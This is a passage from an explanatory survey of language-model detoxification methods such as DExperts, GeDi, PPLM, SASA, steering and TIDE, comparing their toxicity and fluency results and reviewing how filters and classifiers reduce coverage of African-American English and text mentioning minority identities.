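The expert matters because both fine-tuned models have learned the general style of online comments. Subtracting one from the other cancels much of that shared style and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity. DExperts also considers only tokens that the base model ranks among the most likely, so the fine-tuned models can't introduce a word that makes no sense in context.

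The anti-expert needs little data. With about 650 toxic comments and about three minutes of fine-tuning, DExperts reduced toxicity roughly as much as GeDi did. It also lowered the toxicity probability of a small GPT-3 model from 0.515 to 0.111, even though OpenAI's public interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

### Comparing the methods on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues made the first broad comparison of detoxification methods, before GeDi and DExperts were available. Their vocabulary-shift method raises the logits of tokens that training has associated with non-toxic text, regardless of context.

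| Method on GPT-2 | Toxicity probability: non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Attribute conditioning | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Word filter | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shift | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| DAPT | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 |

PPLM appears to do best, but the comparison is biased in its favour. It took 14 seconds per generation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which lowers the toxicity probability. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.17 over 10 continuations would correspond to 0.37 over 25, which is worse than DAPT. Risk varies between prompts, so the actual figure for 25 would probably be lower than 0.37, but we can't conclude from the table that PPLM beats DAPT.

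Liu and colleagues later drew 25 continuations for every method, using GPT-2 Large and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, or 1,000 for PPLM. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model. The times are for one continuation of up to 20 tokens.

| Method on GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
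| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

Here PPLM barely reduced toxicity. Liu and colleagues had to retrain its classifier for the larger model, so the number of draws may not explain the whole difference from the earlier result. GeDi's perplexity more than doubled, although human raters had found no loss of quality when it always chose the most likely token. DExperts had the best balance of toxicity and fluency, but it took three to four times as long as plain GPT-2.

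Human raters also preferred DExperts, but by a smaller margin than you would expect from the toxicity probabilities. They compared single continuations and judged the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse. Most continuations are harmless even without DExperts, so a large improvement in the worst of 25 can be hard to see when raters compare only one from each system.

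Choosing the strength is harder with newer models. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) applied the version with only an anti-expert to models with about 7 billion weights. On prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, this version cut Falcon's toxicity probability from 0.60 to 0.30, but perplexity rose from 10.7 to 28.7. For Llama 2, toxicity probability fell only from 0.58 to 0.45, and perplexity rose from 8.6 to 9.9. Developers also have to train a new anti-expert for each model that divides text into tokens differently, because otherwise the two models' logits don't correspond to the same tokens.

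### Using what the model already represents

Several later methods use what the main model has already learned about toxicity instead of separate expert models. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) introduced a method that prompts the model to show an unwanted behaviour and suppresses the tokens that the prompt makes more likely. The prompted model acts as an anti-expert that needs no extra training. The method's inventors regard it as a way to reduce bias and expect it to need other safeguards.

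SASA draws a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text inside the model. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, ran labelled examples through a model and recorded its internal state at the last token of each. They calculated the average state for each class and, from these averages and the spread of the states, a flat boundary between the classes. For each candidate token, SASA measures the margin, the distance from the resulting state to the boundary, counted as positive on the non-toxic side. A softmax turns the candidates' margins into shares s that add up to 1, and SASA then computes

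new logits = original logits + β × s

Ko and colleagues proved that this formula gives the best possible compromise between a high expected share and closeness to the original predictions, with β setting the balance. On the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, SASA had a toxicity score of 0.426. RAD, which adjusts token probabilities with a separately trained reward model, had a score of 0.481 at about the same perplexity.

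How well SASA works depends heavily on how randomly the model samples. Developers control this with a number called the temperature. They divide the logits by it before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 1 between two logits becomes a gap of 10, so the model nearly always chooses its top token. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran SASA on GPT-2 Large at that temperature, using code from SASA's developers. Average maximum toxicity over three continuations fell only from 0.591 to about 0.58. DExperts did little better, at 0.527, while GeDi reached 0.297. The ranking of decoding methods at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

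Activation steering, which Li and colleagues applied to their models trained on 4chan text, leaves the sampling rule as it was. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, found directions to steer along with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break down an internal state into a few directions from a dictionary of thousands, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Goyal and colleagues fed in a list of profane and derogatory terms, found the directions that responded most often, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. During generation they subtracted a toxic direction v from the internal state x:

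x ← x − αv

Steering can be applied to every token (constant steering), to whole inputs that trigger a toxicity direction, or only to the tokens that trigger it. The strongest constant steering brought GPT-2 Small's toxicity close to zero, but almost none of its continuations remained fluent. Gemma-2-2B fared much better, with toxicity falling to 0.11 and little change in fluency as rated by a language model. Both models' scores on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed stable, so such tests can fail to detect serious damage to a model's writing. Larger dictionaries made steering less effective because they tended to split toxicity into several narrower directions.

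### Searching for a less toxic continuation

In February 2026 Saglam and Kalogerias published TIDE, which needs no training, toxic examples or access to the model's internal calculations. It changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens when they enter the model. TIDE adds random noise U to the embeddings X, has the model write a continuation, and scores its toxicity, Φ. After N such trials it estimates which direction raises toxicity:

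g = average of [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)] / μ × U

where μ sets the size of the noise. It moves X a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5. The changes are so small that the altered embeddings still decode to exactly the same words.

On GPT-2 Large, TIDE cut the share of difficult prompts with a toxic continuation from 64% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5. At a similar average toxicity, RAD produced a toxic continuation for 6.6% of prompts and had a perplexity of 6.3. TIDE could take about 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

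The near-zero rate is partly expected, because TIDE keeps searching until its text scores below 0.5 on Perspective, the same classifier used for the final evaluation. Saglam and Kalogerias also checked the results with a different classifier, Detoxify, and TIDE still had lower toxicity than the other methods at comparable perplexity. A more informative comparison would allow plain resampling the same number of continuations. With N at 16, the value for Llama 3.1 8B, each TIDE step requires 17 continuations, and a developer could instead draw 17 and keep the least toxic. The baselines don't include this option, so it's unclear how much the search adds, especially at higher temperatures, where repeated draws differ more.

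### Instruction-tuned models

Much of this evidence comes from base models, which have had no instruction tuning. The original experiments with PPLM, GeDi and DExperts used base models, as did the 2026 tests of TIDE. The SASA experiments also included Llama-3.1-Instruct, and Goyal and colleagues ran additional experiments on an instruction-tuned Gemma.

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focused on instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights. It steered at most a few dozen attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, chosen by a statistical test as most responsible for toxicity. On prompts based on ToxiGen, Llama 3 8B's average toxicity fell from 0.25 to 0.18, with perplexity unchanged at 13.0. Two people who didn't know which method had produced each text rated a sample of 60 outputs, and their toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184. This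 is weak confirmation, because the difference amounts to three or four texts at most. On another dataset, stronger steering of 72 heads cut toxicity to 0.011, but fluency fell to 0.45 out of 2, and a toxicity score that low can mean that the model has stopped writing sensible sentences.

For chatbots, researchers sometimes use "detoxification" to mean making answers safer, not just less insulting. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, compared the token predictions at different layers of a model and reduced the influence of layers they associated with unsafe output. They tested whether models gave safe answers to requests designed to get around safety training. For an instruction-tuned Qwen2 model, the average share of safe answers rose from 42% to 58%, while a fluency score fell from 7.8 to 7.5. This improvement can't be compared with the reductions in insults and slurs measured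 on GPT-2, because polite instructions for a crime would pass a toxicity test but fail this one.

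## What does detoxification cost, and who bears the cost?

Nearly all detoxification methods rely on a classifier, a word list or human labels to decide what is toxic, and these make more mistakes on text about minorities and text in some dialects. A detoxified model may therefore get worse at language in general, and even worse at predicting text about particular groups or in their dialects, which is called a loss of coverage. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues measured both costs at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

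### How far toxicity fell

The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained new copies on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity on Perspective. They also tried output filtering, in which the model wrote up to four continuations and kept the least toxic, stopping early if a separate classifier scored one below 0.01. The third treatment was PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal state as it writes.

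| Treatment | Toxicity probability: non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Data filter at 0.2 (85% of documents kept) | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Data filter at 0.1 (57% kept) | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Data filter at 0.05 (22% kept) | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three methods | 0.01 | 0.08 |

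Output filtering alone did better than the strictest data filter, without retraining the language model. Adding PPLM to the other two methods did not change these figures.

Human raters judged 300 continuations for each setting and agreed that the treatments reduced toxicity. But as treatment got stronger, they disagreed more often with Perspective's scores for the texts still rated above 0.75. After strong treatment, the raters judged most of those texts non-toxic.

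Some of this rise in the share of false alarms would happen with any imperfect classifier. Suppose that 400 toxic continuations and 50 harmless ones receive high scores, so that 11% of the high scores are false alarms. If detoxification eliminates 95% of the toxic ones and none of the harmless ones, 20 toxic and 50 harmless continuations remain, and 71% of the high scores are false alarms. Lowering the score further would then mostly mean avoiding harmless text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

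### What the model lost

A model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted C4 text about as well as a model roughly a third its size, with 417 million weights, trained on unfiltered data. Filtering also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%. Having less text to learn from may explain some of the decline, although Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets.

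Some of the increase in loss is intended, because a detoxified model should be bad at predicting insults. Loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52 on the most toxic C4 documents, but it also rose from 2.30 to 2.47 on documents with toxicity scores below 0.1. Human ratings of whether the continuations were comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt changed by at most 4%, so ratings of short samples can miss a substantial loss of ability.

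The researchers then compared losses on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about the actresses. It also raised the loss more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The increase was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best, so in this case the filter introduced a disadvantage that wasn't there before.

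The dialect comparison used tweets in African-American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar, and in white-aligned English. Other researchers had separated the two with a statistical model based on tweet locations and US census data. The unfiltered language model already predicted African-American English less well, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77 for white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

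The toxicity of the model's replies to the two dialects is harder to interpret. When the researchers used the tweets as prompts, Perspective gave the unfiltered model a toxicity probability of 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for white-aligned English. After the strictest filtering, the figures were 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters gave the two dialects similar average toxicity ratings, 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 afterwards. With only 100 samples per setting, these ratings can't rule out a modest difference, but they suggest that much of the gap came from how Perspective scores the dialect. Other researchers had mentioned dialect in their instructions to stop raters from mistaking African-American English for abuse. The instructions here didn't, which if anything should have made a gap more likely.

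### Why a small loss gap doesn't prove fairness

A large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small one isn't evidence of fairness. Suppose an output filter accepts any given text with probability at least ε, and the model tries again after each rejection. A text that the model used to write with probability p now appears with probability at least εp. Its total loss, −log p, therefore rises by at most −ln ε. Spread over n tokens, the increase per token is at most

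(−ln ε) / n

A filter that rejected 99% of all texts about female actors and accepted everything else would make those texts up to 100 times rarer. But for texts of 100 tokens, it would raise the loss per token by at most 0.046, because ε is 0.01 and −ln ε is 4.6. The strictest data filter raised loss by more than three times as much on the least toxic C4 documents.

Welbl and colleagues found that choosing the best of several samples raised loss by 0.09 to 0.13 for every group in the Wikipedia test. By this argument, these similar increases could hide a strong bias. The proof covers only output filtering, but the researchers warn that loss can understate the bias of data filtering, fine-tuning and PPLM for similar reasons. Researchers also need to look at what a model writes to find out whether it avoids a group.

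### Identity terms and dialect under four methods

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether the problem was specific to one method. They applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering to a medium-sized GPT-2, using online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They then measured perplexity on tweets, including non-toxic tweets in African-American English, white-aligned tweets with the same meanings, and a separate set of non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Output filtering isn't in the table because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

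| Tweets | Perplexity: untreated | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, white-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| Non-toxic, white-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Non-toxic, African-American English | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Non-toxic, mentioning a minority identity | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

The damage was greatest for harmless tweets that mentioned minorities using the identity terms. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on those tweets, compared with 2.1 on non-toxic white-aligned tweets and only 2.3 on toxic ones. On African-American English it multiplied perplexity by 2.2, barely more than on white-aligned English. But perplexity on African-American English was already about 3 times as high as on white-aligned English in the untreated model, and stronger treatment widened the gap to almost 400 times under the strongest GeDi setting tested.

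Crowd workers compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from plain GPT-2, using as prompts the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in white-aligned English. All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered quality too, and quality fell more for African-American English. The detoxified models were especially likely to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi to plain GPT-2 for staying on topic only half as often with African-American English prompts as with white-aligned ones.

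Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the labelled comments, meaning patterns that go with the toxic label but don't make a text toxic. They describe two sources. Crowd workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Toxic comments also name minority groups unusually often, because a lot of abuse targets them. A classifier can then learn to treat "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity, and a detoxification method that relies on the classifier will steer the model away from the word.

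This explains why such different methods had similar side effects, but Xu and colleagues didn't correct the labels and repeat the experiment. Some of the overall damage also came from training the methods on comments and then applying them to tweets. Xu and colleagues cite a real product, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Whose text did C4's word list remove?

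A simple word list can have this effect too. C4, the collection that Welbl and colleagues used, already excluded every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this step, compared the two versions, and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents.

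The blocklist used to filter the C4 dataset removed 42% of the documents in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In a sample of removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual text, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. When Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the removed documents, they found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Welbl and colleagues trained even their untreated model on C4, so its training data was already missing much of this material.

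The dialect figures are less certain than they look, because they depend on the same statistical model that sorted the tweets. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked native speakers to check C4 documents that this model had labelled as African-American English. The speakers recognised features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents, and in only 23% of those labelled with the highest confidence. Many documents were lists of search terms or artists' names. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for text that the model labels as African-American English, and the rate for text written by speakers of the dialect could be different.

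Keeping more of this text wouldn't necessarily improve coverage either. Of the C4 documents that did show features of the dialect, the native speakers thought 51% were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were marketing posts from companies. The speakers also judged 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to write, although they often disagreed on this.

### Would less biased classifiers help?

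Welbl and colleagues think researchers may be able to avoid the trade-off between toxicity and coverage if they can build less biased classifiers. Xu and colleagues suggest better labelling, which costs more, or training methods that work despite biased labels, though in 2021 they considered those methods far from perfect. Either approach would help most if labelling errors are the cause of the damage.

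In a later study, Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African-American English than white mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A classifier used for Dolma, an open training collection, removed 0.9% and 0.3%. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed nearly equal shares, 0.13% and 0.11%. The gap could differ at thresholds as low as Welbl and colleagues' 0.05, which remove far more harmless text.

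Some of the gap between women and men comes from the filters working as intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed was pornographic actor. Two quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women, but they cannot replace toxicity filters. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters had marked as harmful.

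These studies show that bias varies between filters, so a developer's choice of filter matters. They don't test the proposal, which would require training models with a more biased and a less biased classifier and comparing their toxicity and coverage. For commercial models, outsiders often can't check which filter the developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers don't release their filters. They also found that some reports, including those on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention filtering out harmful text.

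### Implicit toxicity

Classifiers that overrate the toxicity of text containing the word "gay" can also miss politely worded contempt for gay people. Both errors harm minorities, because the model avoids harmless text about them and can still produce stereotypes. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) tried to measure the second problem by repeating the DExperts experiment on the smallest GPT-2, with one continuation per prompt. On RealToxicityPrompts, DExperts reduced the share of continuations with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen, whose prompts express prejudice without slurs, 1.5% of continuations still reached that score.

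Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts is weaker against implicit toxicity. That is plausible, since its anti-expert learned from comments that were mostly openly abusive, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. They didn't run untreated GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so the 1.5% failure rate could be a large improvement or none. The ToxiGen continuations were also longer, at 30 tokens instead of 20. More seriously, they scored the texts with Perspective, which could easily miss the toxicity of a claim that a group is poor because it doesn't value education. The real failure rate may therefore be much higher.

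### Languages other than English

All these experiments were in English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) concludes that detoxification often works less well in languages with little training text. Models also tended to be more toxic in such languages on one benchmark in the survey, which has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages.

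Each method is hard to extend to other languages. Data filters need classifiers that recognize local idioms and reclaimed slurs. DExperts needs toxic and non-toxic examples in every language, and for many languages nobody has collected enough. Developers can translate a text into English, detoxify it and translate it back, but this can change its meaning and remove cultural cues. RLHF data are mostly in English. The effects of preference training can carry over to other languages, especially when the feedback covers many of them, but English-speaking raters' ideas of what is offensive can carry over too.

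Dan and colleagues also warn that detoxification can suppress dialect and make output in languages with little data more generic or English-like. They ran no new tests, and the published results they reviewed come from different models, classifiers and definitions of harm. The survey therefore supports the general pattern but does not estimate how much worse any one language fares.

### Dialect in models trained on human feedback

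Most current chatbots have had RLHF or similar training, unlike the models in the 2021 experiments. Researchers have measured dialect harm in such models mainly as prejudice or a preference for standard English, not as lost coverage. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt named their race, but made negative associations when only the dialect implied it. Training had apparently suppressed open prejudice but left a less visible form. But in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), where models judged the writers of paired tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness, naming the dialect made the bias worse.

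The reward models used in RLHF may contribute to the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers that had a known preferred answer. When automatic rules converted the prompts and answers into African-American English, the reward models chose the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often on average. They also favoured standard English replies, even to prompts in African-American English. The converted text could sound unnatural, though, and results on text written by people were mixed, with slightly more reward models favouring African-American English than standard English.

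Finished models show a similar preference for standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) covers six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion weights. Five preferred a continuation with "I'm going to" over one with "Imma" after the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes". All six leaned towards standard English across a large set of tweets, even after an opening in African-American English. This matters most when a model edits or continues someone's writing. It may matter less in a chatbot's replies, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

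Neither experiment isolates the effect of RLHF. Mire and colleagues tested reward models, not the chatbots trained with them, and the six instruction-tuned models could have acquired their preference in pretraining. Measuring how much RLHF reduces coverage would mean comparing a model's loss on the same African-American English text before and after that training.
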